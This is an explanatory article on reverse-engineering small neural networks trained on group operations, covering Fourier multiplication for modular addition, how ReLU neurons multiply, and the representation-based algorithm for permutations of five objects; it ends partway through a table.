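# What algorithms small neural networks learn, and how circuit explanations of them are checked

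## What does it mean to reverse-engineer a small network?

A neural network turns an input into an output through many multiplications, additions and simple cut-offs. During training, an optimisation program sets the numbers the network multiplies by, called weights. It starts from random values and changes them a little at a time until the outputs match the correct answers on a set of examples. Nobody chooses the method the trained network uses to reach its answers, and the weights carry no description of it. Mechanistic interpretability, also called reverse engineering, is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to recover this method. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) defines it as the study of a network's inner computations and their translation into algorithms that people can understand.

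Commercial language models have billions of weights and handle tasks for which nobody can list all the correct outputs. One line of research therefore starts with very small networks and tasks from elementary algebra. One such task is addition modulo 113, which means adding two whole numbers between 0 and 112 and keeping the remainder after division by 113. A researcher who trains a network on this task has all of its weights, all 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible inputs, and the correct answer to each. The researcher can measure the network's exact accuracy by running it on every input, but still wants a description of the steps that the weights carry out. Because the mathematics of the task is fully understood, the researcher can compare that description with it.

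Small networks also test whether reverse-engineering works. If researchers cannot agree on an explanation of a network they can inspect completely, they have less reason to trust explanations of larger ones. Another reason to study small networks is the universality hypothesis, the conjecture that different networks learn similar internal mechanisms when they train on similar tasks. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) points out that findings about toy networks would transfer to the models people use if the hypothesis held, but that much of the effort put into studying them would be better spent elsewhere if it did not.

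### The task

The format goes back to *Grokking* (2022), in which Power, Burda and colleagues trained small transformers to complete operation tables. Each table has a row for every possible first element a, a column for every possible second element b, and the result c in each cell. The network sees some of the cells during training and has to fill in the rest, which *Grokking* compares to solving a Sudoku.

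Each element enters the network as an abstract symbol, in practice a one-hot vector, which is a list of zeros with a single 1 at the element's position. The network never receives a number in decimal notation, so at the start of training the symbol for 5 is no closer to the symbol for 6 than to the symbol for 90. Anything the trained weights encode about order or wrap-around comes from the cells of the table. Power and colleagues note that a network therefore can't distinguish multiplying non-zero remainders modulo a prime p from adding modulo p − 1, because the two tasks differ only in how the symbols are named.

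Two versions of the task recur in the literature. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) used addition modulo 113 and trained on 30% of the pairs, or roughly 3,800. Chughtai and colleagues mainly used the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. Given two rearrangements, the network must identify the single rearrangement that has the same effect as applying both in succession. They trained on 40% of the 14,400 pairs. Both groups used the remaining pairs as the test set.

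### From a pair of inputs to a list of scores

Chughtai and colleagues' main network has one hidden layer. An embedding, a table with one row of 256 numbers for each element, converts a into its row. A separate table does the same for b, because the order of the inputs can matter. The network joins the two rows and feeds the resulting 512 numbers to 128 neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of these numbers, called its pre-activation, and then applies ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. A last matrix, the unembedding, converts the 128 results into one score, called a logit, for each possible answer c. The network predicts the answer with the highest logit.

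Nothing nonlinear happens between the embedding and the weighted sum, so one can multiply those two stages together in advance. Each neuron i then reduces to three lists: a number Lᵢ(a) for every possible left input, a number Rᵢ(b) for every possible right input, and a number Uᵢ(c) for every possible answer. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, write the whole network in this form, with a constant B(c) added for each answer:

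logit(c | a, b) = B(c) + Σᵢ Uᵢ(c) · ReLU(Lᵢ(a) + Rᵢ(b))

With 120 elements and 128 neurons, the lists hold 46,080 numbers. Reverse-engineering the network means finding out why combining those numbers in this way gives the correct c the highest logit. The explanation has to involve the ReLU, because without it each logit would be the sum of one term that depends on a and another that depends on b, and no such sum can favour the correct answer for every pair.

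Addition modulo 2 is small enough to follow by hand. The inputs are 0 or 1, and the answer is 1 exactly when they differ. Chughtai and colleagues note that two neurons suffice, one with pre-activation a − b and the other with b − a. When the inputs are equal, both neurons output 0. When they differ, one pre-activation is 1 and the other is −1, which ReLU turns into 0, so the outputs sum to 1. The unembedding can use this sum as the logit for the answer "1", and the bias can give the answer "0" a constant logit of ½. The logit for "1" is then 1 when the inputs differ and 0 when they are equal, so the correct answer has the higher logit for all four input pairs.

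The other standard model is a one-layer transformer, a reduced version of the architecture behind language models. Nanda and colleagues gave it the sequence "a b =" and read the answer at the equals sign. The network turns each symbol into a vector of 128 numbers and adds a learned vector for its position. Four attention heads then copy information from the positions of a and b to the position of the equals sign, in proportions that the network computes from the symbols. The mixture passes through 512 ReLU neurons, and an output matrix and an unembedding turn their activations into 113 logits. Information can also bypass the neurons, but Nanda and colleagues found that their networks relied little on this path, so the logits are approximately one fixed matrix applied to the neuron activations. Chughtai and colleagues left attention out of their main network because they expected the task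 not to need it, but they also trained transformers of Nanda and colleagues' design for comparison.

Training lowers the loss, which is small when the correct answer's logit is much higher than the others. A network that was purely guessing, giving all 120 rearrangements the same logit, would have a loss of about 4.8. Chughtai and colleagues' main network ended with a loss near 0.000002. Both teams also applied weight decay, which steadily pulls every weight towards zero, and trained for a long time, with 40,000 passes through the training pairs for addition and 250,000 for rearrangements.

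### Groups, through six permutations

Addition modulo 113 and the rearrangement of five objects are both groups. A group is a set with an operation that combines any two elements into a third. The operation must be associative, there must be an identity element that changes nothing, and every element must have an inverse that undoes it. The permutations of three objects form a group small enough to list in full: the identity e; the swaps (12), (13) and (23); and the 3-cycles r, which sends 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1, and r⁻¹, its inverse.

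The product ab means "first do b, then a". Doing (23) and then (12) gives r, whereas doing (12) and then (23) gives r⁻¹, so order matters. This is also true for permutations of five objects, but not for addition.

A subgroup is a subset of a group that is itself a group. The identity e and the swap (12) form one, since doing the swap twice gives e. Multiplying every element of a subgroup by one fixed element gives a coset. For example, multiplying {e, (12)} on the left by (13) gives {(13), r}, whose members both send object 3 to place 1. The other left cosets are {e, (12)}, whose members leave 3 where it is, and {(23), r⁻¹}, whose members send 3 to place 2. These three cosets divide the six permutations into non-overlapping pairs, and knowing which one a permutation belongs to tells you only where it sends object 3. Multiplying on the right divides the permutations differently. The right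 coset {(13), r⁻¹}, for instance, contains the permutations that send object 1 to place 3.

A representation assigns a matrix to each group element so that multiplying the matrices reproduces the group operation: ρ(ab) = ρ(a)ρ(b). For permutations of three objects, the obvious choice is the 3 × 3 permutation matrices, which shuffle the entries of a vector. These matrices all leave the vector (1, 1, 1) unchanged, so the representation splits into a trivial part, which acts on the line through that vector, and a part that acts on the plane perpendicular to it. In that plane, the three objects correspond to the corners of an equilateral triangle. The 3-cycles rotate the triangle by 120 degrees in either direction, and the swaps reflect it. No line through the origin in this plane is mapped to itself by all six matrices, so the two-dimensional representation does not split further. Such a representation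 is called an irreducible representation, or irrep.

The group has three irreps. Besides the two-dimensional one there is the trivial irrep, which assigns 1 to everything, and the sign irrep, which assigns −1 to the swaps and 1 to the rest. The character of an element is the trace of its matrix, the sum of the entries on the diagonal:

| Irrep | Identity | Each of the three swaps | Each of the two 3-cycles |
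|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sign | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Two-dimensional | 2 | 0 | −1 |

You can check the last row without writing out any rotation. The trace of a permutation matrix counts the objects that stay in place, which is 3 for the identity, 1 for a swap and 0 for a 3-cycle. Removing the trivial part subtracts 1 from each, leaving 2, 0 and −1.

In the two-dimensional row, the identity has a larger value than any other element. Chughtai and colleagues prove more generally that the trace of a d-dimensional real representation of a finite group never exceeds d, and equals d only when the matrix is the identity matrix. Since abc⁻¹ is the identity exactly when c = ab, a character can serve as a score for candidate answers, and the algorithm they propose for all finite groups uses this. The sign irrep alone would not be enough, because it assigns the same number to all three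 swaps. The two-dimensional irrep gives different elements different matrices, and mathematicians call such a representation faithful.

### Addition as rotation, and the Fourier basis

The numbers 0 to n − 1 form a group under addition modulo n. The identity is 0, and the inverse of a is n − a. The group's irreps are rotations of the plane. Each irrep has a whole-number frequency k and maps x to a rotation by kx/n of a full circle. With n = 113 and k = 1, the numbers 5 and 110 map to rotations by 5/113 and 110/113 of a circle. Together these make one full turn plus 2/113, which is the same as the rotation for 2, the correct sum. Because a full turn brings every point back to where it started, combining rotations gives the right answer without a separate step to subtract n.

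The matrix for x contains only the cosine and sine of the angle 2πkx/n, and its character is 2cos(2πkx/n). Frequencies k and n − k describe the same rotations in opposite directions, which leaves 56 distinct frequencies for n = 113. A constant, 56 cosines and 56 sines make up the 113 functions of the discrete Fourier basis, and every list of 113 numbers can be written as a weighted sum of them in exactly one way. Rewriting a list in this basis adds no information, but it can expose a pattern. For example, a neuron's list Lᵢ may look irregular number by number and still be a single wave.

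Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, present the ordinary Fourier transform as a special case of a transform that exists for every finite group. The matrix entries of the irreps take the place of the waves. For three objects, the irreps supply 1 + 1 + 4 = 6 functions, as many as there are permutations. S5, the group of the 120 permutations of five objects, has irreps of dimension 1, 1, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6, whose squares add up to 120. Researchers can therefore ask which irreps appear in the weights of any network in this family, just as they ask which frequencies appear in a network that adds.

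### Circuits, ablation and grokking

A circuit is a part of a network (some weights, neurons or attention heads) that together carries out a describable computation, such as the pair of neurons that adds modulo 2. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the reason for working with circuits: a catalogue of what a network encodes at one layer does not show how later layers combine it into behaviour. In the 1990s, Giles, Omlin and colleagues used a different kind of model for recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time. They sorted a network's internal states into a finite number of groups and described the network as an automaton that moves between those groups.

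Ablation is the basic test of a proposed circuit. The researcher removes a component, or replaces its output, and measures how the network's performance changes. If the explanation is correct, deleting the parts it relies on should ruin the network's predictions, and deleting everything else should leave them intact.

Nearly all of these networks also show grokking, a sudden rise in accuracy on unseen examples long after the network has fitted its training examples. Power and colleagues, who first reported it, trained a transformer on half of the table for division modulo 97. It fitted that half within 1,000 optimisation steps but needed close to a million to do as well on the other half. Outside operation tables, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) induced grokking on images, language and molecules in *Omnigrok*, and Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) found it in linear regression and other models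 that are not neural networks in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*. For reverse engineering, grokking mainly helps researchers decide when to analyse a network, because one that has only memorised its training pairs has no general method to find. Stander and colleagues restricted their analysis to networks that had reached perfect test accuracy.

### Several algorithms, one set of outputs

Perfect accuracy does not show which method a network uses, because even addition modulo 2 can be solved in more than one way. The two neurons above could be replaced with neurons whose pre-activations are a + b and a + b − 1, with unembedding weights of 1 and −2 for the answer "1". The logit for "1" would then be 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when exactly one of them is 1, and 2 − 2 = 0 when both are 1. These logits match the original network's on every input, but the original network tests whether the inputs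 differ, while the replacement counts the ones and corrects for a count of two. An explanation is faithful when it describes the computation the network performs, not just one that gives the same outputs. This sense of "faithful" is unrelated to faithful representations.

Anyone who can read the weights can tell these two networks apart. This is harder with larger networks, partly because one network may contain several methods at once. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024), Zhong and colleagues showed in 2023 that networks can learn at least two algorithms for modular addition, known as "clock" and "pizza", and can run different algorithms in parallel.

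One set of weights can also have several explanations, at least under the criteria researchers currently apply, so full access to the weights does not guarantee a unique answer. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports a direct test on networks so small that a computer could enumerate every candidate explanation. The networks computed Boolean functions, a class that includes addition modulo 2. Several circuits reproduced the behaviour of the same network, a single circuit allowed several interpretations, and more than one algorithm passed the causal tests that researchers use to confirm an explanation.

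The best-known dispute of this kind concerns networks trained on the permutations of five objects. Chughtai and colleagues concluded in 2023 that their networks multiply representation matrices. A year later, Stander and colleagues trained networks of the same design on the same task and concluded that the neurons test for membership in cosets. After a long effort to work out why the two accounts differed, Stander and colleagues wrote that even in this setting it is "incredibly difficult to do interpretability research and be confident about one's conclusions". Wu and colleagues attribute the disagreement to a lack of rigorous ways to evaluate explanations.

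## How does a small transformer add two numbers modulo 113?

The one-layer transformer that Nanda and colleagues trained in 2023 adds by rotation. It turns a and b into angles, adds the angles, and gives each candidate answer c a score that is highest when the angle for c equals the total. They call the procedure Fourier multiplication. For one frequency k, write ω for 2πk/113, the angle that corresponds to a step of 1. There are three steps:

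1. The embedding turns a into cos(ωa) and sin(ωa), and b into cos(ωb) and sin(ωb). These are the coordinates of two points on a circle.
2. The attention heads and neurons combine the four numbers into the coordinates of the point for a + b, using the addition formulas from trigonometry:
   cos(ω(a+b)) = cos(ωa)cos(ωb) − sin(ωa)sin(ωb)
   sin(ω(a+b)) = sin(ωa)cos(ωb) + cos(ωa)sin(ωb)
3. The output matrix and the unembedding compute a score for every c:
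   cos(ω(a+b−c)) = cos(ω(a+b))cos(ωc) + sin(ω(a+b))sin(ωc)

The network does this at several frequencies and adds up the scores. Step 3 is easy because cos(ωc) and sin(ωc) don't depend on the input, so they can be stored in the weights as fixed numbers. Step 2 is harder because it multiplies a number that depends on a by a number that depends on b, and a layer of weights can only add such numbers.

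### An example modulo 7

Take a = 5 and b = 4, whose sum modulo 7 is 2. At frequency 1, ω is one seventh of a full turn. The point for 5 has coordinates (−0.22, −0.97) and the point for 4 has coordinates (−0.90, −0.43). The first addition formula gives (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) = −0.22, and the second gives 0.97. The point (−0.22, 0.97) is exactly where the number 2 sits on the circle. Step 3 then compares this point with the point for each candidate:

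| Candidate c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score at frequency 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Score at frequency 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Sum | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

Frequency 1 alone gives the right answer, 2, the highest score, but its neighbours 1 and 3 come close, with 0.62 against 1. At frequency 2, a step of 1 covers two sevenths of the circle, so 1 and 3 are far from 2, and the closest wrong answers are 5 and 6. No wrong answer scores well at both frequencies, so when the scores are added, the best wrong answer gets 0.40, while the right answer gets 2. Adding frequency 3, the only one left, would raise the right answer's score to 3 and bring every wrong answer's score to −0.5.

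With 113 numbers on the circle, a single frequency separates the answers far less well. Whatever the frequency, some wrong answer lies one 113th of a turn from the right one and scores 0.998. To make the right logit 10 points higher than that wrong answer's, the network would have to multiply the wave by about 6,500, but weight decay penalises the large weights this would need. Nanda and colleagues show how a second frequency helps. At frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, because 14 × 8 = 112 is almost a full turn. At frequency 35, the same answer scores −0.990. An answer that is off by 16 scores above 0.96 at both frequencies, but well below zero at frequency 52. If the five frequencies in their main network had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and the highest-scoring wrong answer, which is off by 16, would score about 2.6.

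### The evidence in the weights

Nanda and colleagues found these frequencies by rewriting the embedding in the Fourier basis. Only 6 of the 56 possible frequencies had components of noticeable size. Five of the six also mattered in later parts of the network, and these are its key frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

The matrix that maps neuron activations to logits has the same structure. Nanda and colleagues rebuilt it from the cosines and sines of the five key frequencies, with an error of less than 0.55% of the matrix's size. So the logits depend on ten weighted sums of neuron activations, two for each frequency. If the proposed algorithm is right, the sum that multiplies cos(ωc) should be a multiple of cos(ω(a+b)).

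The measured sums nearly fit this pattern. At frequency 14, for example, the sum is 44.6 cos(ωa)cos(ωb) − 43.6 sin(ωa)sin(ωb) plus smaller terms. The addition formula requires the two coefficients to be equal, and they differ by about 2%. A single multiple of cos(ω(a+b)) accounts for 93.2% of this sum's variance across all input pairs. For the ten sums, the corresponding figures range from 93.2% to 98.2%.

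A weighted sum of five waves cos(ω(a+b−c)), with one fitted coefficient per frequency, explains 95% of the variance in the logits. Any score that depends only on how far c is from a + b can be written as a sum of waves, so the fit is informative mainly because it needs only 5 of the 56 frequencies.

Individual neurons also tend to specialise in one frequency. For 433 of the 512, a degree 2 polynomial in the sines and cosines of a single frequency explains more than 85% of the variance in the activation. Step 2 needs degree 2 terms for products such as cos(ωa)cos(ωb). The 44 neurons for frequency 14 affect the logits almost only through the cosine and sine of that frequency.

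The attention heads do some of the multiplication before the neurons. Each head splits its attention between a and b, and the share that goes to a is close to ½ + γ(cos(ωa+θ) − cos(ωb+θ)) for constants γ and θ. This formula explains 97.9% to 99.1% of the variance, depending on the head. The head then multiplies these shares by what it copies from a and b. If it copies cos(ωa) and cos(ωb), and θ is 0, the result is the average of the two plus γ(cos(ωa) − cos(ωb))². Expanding the square gives a term containing the product cos(ωa)cos(ωb).

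Only two of the four heads work this way, one at frequency 35 and one at frequency 52. The attention of the other two varies at frequency 42 but with opposite signs, so the share one places on a equals the share the other places on b. Because these two heads also copy nearly the same information, the variation cancels and together they just make the embedding larger. The neurons therefore have to compute the products at frequencies 14, 41 and 42.

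### What happens when parts are removed

A good fit could still miss something the network relies on. Nanda and colleagues therefore replaced parts of the network with the formulas, or deleted them, and measured the loss on pairs outside the training set:

| Change | Test loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the 433 neurons with their polynomials | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the terms in cos(ω(a+b)) and sin(ω(a+b)) in each neuron | 5.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
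| Keep only the ten weighted sums of neuron activations | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Delete those ten sums and keep everything else | 5.27 |
| Keep only the key frequencies in the logits | 7.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Replace the logits with the five fitted waves | 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ |

Deleting the ten sums leaves the network worse than uniform guessing, which would have a loss of 4.73. Removing any one of the key frequencies from the logits also raises the loss considerably, while removing any other frequency does not. Both results match the explanation's predictions. In most rows the loss even falls, which suggests that the deleted parts contribute small errors. The formula therefore describes a slightly better adder than the network, whose logits contain 5% of variance that the five waves leave out.

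These tests concern one training run, but Nanda and colleagues repeated the main ones on four more networks with different random seeds. Each had three or four key frequencies, which varied between networks. Deleting the key frequencies raised the loss to between 6.5 and 11, and deleting everything else lowered it. They also found variants of the algorithm in two-layer transformers and in networks that add modulo 53 or modulo 109.

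The waves fit some networks less closely than others. One network, trained on 80% of the pairs, had only two key frequencies, and the waves explained 64% of the variance in its logits. The waves explained 71% to 74% in three networks trained with dropout, which randomly switched off a fifth of the neurons at a time during training. Those three networks were also slightly less accurate, at about 99.6%.

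### How a neuron that only adds can multiply

Nanda and colleagues (2023) describe the network as fully reverse-engineered, and *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) still describes modular addition that way. But Yip, Agrawal and colleagues pointed out in *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) that the 2023 analysis established what goes into the neurons and what comes out, without explaining how ReLU turns one into the other. A ReLU neuron adds its inputs and sets negative results to zero, and neither operation looks like multiplication.

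The explanation starts from an identity for the sum of two cosines:

cos x + cos y = 2 cos((x−y)/2) cos((x+y)/2)

Consider a group of neurons that share one frequency. Each has its own phase φ, an angle that shifts its wave sideways, and its pre-activation is cos(ωa+φ) + cos(ωb+φ). By the identity, this equals

2 cos(ω(a−b)/2) · cos(ω(a+b)/2 + φ)

The sum of two waves is thus already a product of two factors. One depends on a − b and is the same for every neuron in the group. The other depends on a + b, but at half the required angle.

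ReLU then doubles the angle. If the first factor is positive, we can move it outside the ReLU, which leaves ReLU(cos x) with x = ω(a+b)/2 + φ. If it is negative, we can move its absolute value outside, which leaves ReLU(−cos x), the same result as adding half a turn to φ. The output weights below contain 2φ, so adding half a turn to φ doesn't change them, and with evenly spread phases the total stays the same.

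ReLU(cos x) is a wave with its lower halves cut off. Like any periodic function, it is a sum of pure waves:

ReLU(cos x) = 1/π + ½ cos x + (2/3π) cos 2x − (2/15π) cos 4x + …

The useful term is cos 2x, because 2x = ω(a+b) + 2φ contains the full angle. To pick it out, let each neuron contribute to the logit of c with weight cos(ωc + 2φ). Multiplying two cosines gives half the cosine of the difference of their angles plus half the cosine of the sum. For the cos 2x term, the difference is ω(a+b−c). The phase has dropped out, so all neurons push this part of the logit in the same direction. Every other term still contains φ and is positive for some neurons and negative for others. If the phases are evenly spread around the circle, these terms nearly cancel, and N neurons together contribute approximately

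N · (2/3π) · |cos(ω(a−b)/2)| · cos(ω(a+b−c))

This works even with a few neurons. In the earlier example of 5 + 4 modulo 7 at frequency 1, five neurons with phases 0°, 72°, 144°, 216° and 288° have activations of 0, 0.99, 1.74, 0.08 and 0 after ReLU. Multiplying these by the output weights and adding gives 1.02 for the right answer, 2. The answers 3 and 1 get 0.65 and 0.62, and all others are negative. The formula predicts 0.96 for the right answer and 0.60 for each neighbour, so the five-neuron values for these three answers are within about 10% of the predictions.

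The factor |cos(ω(a−b)/2)| is a weakness of the "pizza" algorithm that the "clock" algorithm doesn't share. It shrinks all the scores when a and b lie nearly opposite each other on the circle, though it can't change which answer comes first. Modulo 7, at frequency 1, the factor falls to 0.22 when the inputs differ by 3. At frequency 2 it is 0.90 for the same pair, which is another advantage of using more than one frequency.

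### The sum as numerical integration

Yip and colleagues checked this account in transformers that add modulo 59 with attention fixed at one half for both inputs, which leaves all the multiplying to the neurons. Their main network had the key frequencies 12, 18, 21 and 22. Most of its neurons were close to pure waves, with one frequency explaining more than 96% of the variance in the pre-activation. The phase of a neuron's output weights was almost exactly twice its input phase, as the derivation requires. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same doubling in ReLU networks without attention.

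The phases of a trained network aren't perfectly even, though, and neurons differ in the size of their weights. Yip and colleagues deal with this by reading the sum over neurons as numerical integration, the method of estimating the area under a curve with rectangles. Each neuron supplies one rectangle. Its phase fixes the place along the curve where the height is measured, and its weights fix the width. With infinitely many neurons, the sum would become an integral with an exact value:

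∫ ReLU[cos(ω(a+b)/2 + φ)] · cos(ωc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(ω(a+b−c)), with φ running from −π to π

A finite network approximates this value by adding up the areas of rectangles, one for each neuron. To bound the error, Yip and colleagues split ReLU(x) into x/2 and |x|/2. The x/2 part integrates to zero, so they bounded the error of the |x|/2 part. Its curve never has a slope steeper than 2, so at a distance t from a neuron's sample point, the rectangle's height is wrong by at most 2t. Adding up these maximum errors over all the rectangles gives a limit on the total error. They then added a term for output phases that are not exactly double the input phases.

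Neither calculation involves a, b or c, so a single pass through the neurons covers every possible input, in time proportional to the number of neurons. Checking the layer by brute force means running every neuron on each of the 59 × 59 = 3,481 pairs. Yip and colleagues use this saving as a measure of understanding, because someone who knows why the layer works can skip most of the work of trying every input.

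The guarantee is loose, however. These are the errors for the four key frequencies, as a fraction of the average size of the integral:

| Frequency | 12 | 18 | 21 | 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual error, by brute force | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Guaranteed limit, in linear time | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.48 |

Assuming that the integral is always zero would give an error of 1. All four limits are below that, so the explanation does prove something about the layer, but they are 10 to 16 times larger than the true errors. Yip and colleagues attribute the difference to cancellation between neighbouring rectangles, which they could not calculate efficiently. The limits also cover only the main waves in the neuron layer and omit some smaller terms, so they don't guarantee that the network's answers are correct.

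Yip and colleagues trained 151 such networks. In 100 of them, each neuron's input and output weights had the same main frequency. Of these 100, 78 showed the doubled phase clearly at all key frequencies and 54 had roughly even phases. Integration was still accurate in most cases, with errors below 0.1 for 295 of the 358 combinations of network and key frequency in this group. The calculation excluded the other 51 networks, so the account has firm support for about two thirds of the 151.

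The main network's neurons follow the pizza derivation, but the clock formula, which lacks the factor for a − b, fitted its logits better, explaining 98% of the variance against 86% for the pizza formula. Yip and colleagues traced this to a second, weaker wave in each neuron, usually at twice the main frequency. On its own, this wave would contribute −(π/2) cos(ω(a−b)) cos(ω(a+b−c)) to the logits. When a and b lie nearly opposite each other, cos(ω(a−b)) is close to −1, so the contribution favours the right answer where the main wave is weakest. The two waves share a single ReLU, so their effects don't add, but the combined result is still cos(ω(a+b−c)) times a factor that depends only on a − b. An analysis that kept one frequency per neuron and discarded the rest as noise would have missed the second wave's effect.

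### Writing the weights by hand

If waves with matched phases are enough to add, it should be possible to write down a working network without training one. Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, did this for a network with one hidden layer and no attention. To make the algebra exact, he replaced ReLU with squaring, which multiplies directly because (x + y)² contains 2xy. Each neuron has a frequency and three phases, and its weights for the two inputs and the answer are

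cos(ωa + φ₁), cos(ωb + φ₂) and cos(ωc + φ₃), with φ₁ + φ₂ = φ₃

Squaring the pre-activation produces several waves, one of which is cos(ω(a+b) + φ₁ + φ₂). The condition on the phases lines this wave up with the output weight, so it contributes cos(ω(a+b−c)) in every neuron. If φ₁ and φ₂ are otherwise random, all the other waves cancel as the number of neurons grows. The same cancellation occurs in the ReLU network, where φ₁ = φ₂ = φ and φ₃ = 2φ. Gromov also measured 100% accuracy using his weights with ReLU, though this required more neurons. He has no proof for that case.

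The weights in Gromov's trained networks resembled the hand-written ones. They were periodic, and φ₁ + φ₂ − φ₃ clustered around zero. The trained networks also reached perfect accuracy with fewer neurons than the hand-written version, because training can adjust the phases so that the unwanted waves cancel better than they do with random phases. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) extends the construction to sums of more than two numbers and finds qualitatively similar weights in a network trained to add four numbers modulo 11.

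The hand-written network differs from Nanda and colleagues' transformer in that it uses every available frequency, just as the modulo-7 example used all three, so that all wrong answers get nearly the same low score. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), trained networks with one hidden layer and no attention also use all the frequencies, while one-layer transformers use far fewer.

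Gromov showed that the trained weights are roughly single waves, and he also measured the waves' phases, which his formula depends on. Yip and colleagues understate this evidence when they object that he showed only the single waves, which would not establish that the network uses his formula. But Gromov did not delete parts of the trained network to see which ones it needed, as Nanda and colleagues did with theirs.

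## What algorithm did Chughtai, Chan and Nanda propose for any group?

The rotations that add modulo 113 are one case of a method that works for every finite group. Chughtai and colleagues proposed this method in 2023 and named it group composition via representations, or GCR. Where modular addition uses two-by-two rotation matrices, GCR uses the matrices of any representation ρ of the group. It has three steps:

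1. Look up the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. Multiply them. Because ρ is a representation, the product ρ(a)ρ(b) is ρ(ab), the matrix of the correct answer.
3. For every candidate c, compute the trace of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹). This is the character of abc⁻¹, and it becomes the logit of c.

Steps 1 and 3 need only fixed weights. The embedding can store the entries of ρ(a) for every a, as it stores cosines and sines in a network that adds. Step 3 takes the trace of the product of two d × d matrices, ρ(ab) and ρ(c⁻¹). This trace is a sum of d² terms, each an entry of ρ(ab) times an entry of ρ(c⁻¹). The unembedding can hold the entries of ρ(c⁻¹) as weights, so only step 2 needs the neurons, as in modular addition.

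Chughtai and colleagues credit the core idea to Sam Marks and knew of no earlier description of the algorithm. They report that networks trained on seven groups all use it, but their most detailed evidence comes from one network trained on S5, the group of permutations of five objects.

### Why the right answer scores highest

If c is the right answer, abc⁻¹ is the identity. Its matrix is the d × d identity matrix, so the score is d. The algorithm works only if no other candidate has a score above d.

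Raising any element of a finite group to the power n, where n is the size of the group, gives the identity, so the element's matrix M satisfies Mⁿ = I. The trace of M is the sum of its d eigenvalues, the (possibly complex) numbers by which M multiplies certain vectors without otherwise changing them. Because Mⁿ = I, every eigenvalue raised to the power n equals 1, so it lies on the circle of radius 1 around 0 in the complex plane. The real part of a number on this circle is at most 1, and it equals 1 only for the number 1. The trace of a real matrix is real, so it is the sum of the eigenvalues' real parts and cannot exceed d.

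A candidate can reach d only if all the eigenvalues of its M are 1. Some matrices other than the identity have this property, such as a shear, which slides points sideways in proportion to their height. But repeating a shear slides the points further each time, so it can't satisfy Mⁿ = I. In higher dimensions, the same argument rules out every matrix with this property except the identity.

The right answer therefore always has the highest score, though other answers can tie with it. A wrong answer c ties whenever ρ(c) = ρ(ab). A faithful representation prevents ties because it gives every element a different matrix. The sign irrep of S5, which is not faithful, maps 60 permutations to 1 and the other 60 to −1, so 60 answers always share the highest score. In *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026) prove that a network whose embeddings encode only the sign cannot exceed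 an accuracy of 1/60, regardless of its depth or training time. Every irrep of S5 with more than one dimension is faithful, as Wu and colleagues note, so any one of them is enough for GCR.

A network can also add up the characters of several irreps. Each character is largest at c = ab, so the sum is too. Jeong and colleagues call a set of irreps faithful if the identity is the only element that all of them map to the identity matrix. The individual irreps needn't be faithful. In addition modulo 6, for example, frequency 2 has the same character value at 0 and 3, and frequency 3 has the same value at 0, 2 and 4, but only 0 gives the largest value for both. Modulo 113, every frequency from 1 to 56 is faithful because 113 is prime, so one frequency is enough to single out the right answer, and adding more only increases its lead.

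### Modular addition as a special case

For addition modulo n, ρ(x) is a rotation matrix. With ω = 2πk/n, its first row is (cos ωx, −sin ωx) and its second is (sin ωx, cos ωx). Multiplying the matrices for a and b gives a matrix whose first column contains the two addition formulas from Nanda and colleagues' Fourier multiplication. Multiplying again by the matrix for −c and taking the trace gives 2cos(ω(a+b−c)), which is twice the score in their algorithm. The key frequencies are the irreps the network uses.

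A 2 × 2 rotation matrix contains only two different numbers up to sign, while the smallest faithful irreps of S5 have 4 × 4 matrices with 16 independent entries.

### Scoring the permutations of five objects

One of these four-dimensional irreps, called the standard irrep, comes from the 5 × 5 permutation matrices in the same way as the two-dimensional irrep for three objects. Its character is therefore the number of objects the permutation leaves in place, minus one.

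Step 3 takes the character of abc⁻¹, which leaves as many objects in place as ab and c send to the same place. In the standard irrep, a candidate c therefore scores one less than the number of objects it places correctly. Suppose b swaps 1 and 2, while a sends 1 to 2, 2 to 3, 3 to 4, 4 to 5 and 5 to 1. Doing b and then a sends objects 1 to 5 to places 3, 2, 4, 5 and 1. A candidate that sends them to 2, 3, 4, 5 and 1 places three correctly and scores 2. No permutation can place exactly four correctly, because the fifth object would have only its correct place left. The right answer therefore scores 4, and the best wrong answers score 2.

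The 120 candidates fall into seven types, according to how abc⁻¹ rearranges the objects:

| abc⁻¹ | Number of candidates | Objects placed correctly | Standard | Sign | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity (right answer) | 1 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| One swap | 10 | 3 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| One 3-cycle | 20 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Two separate swaps | 15 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| One 4-cycle | 30 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
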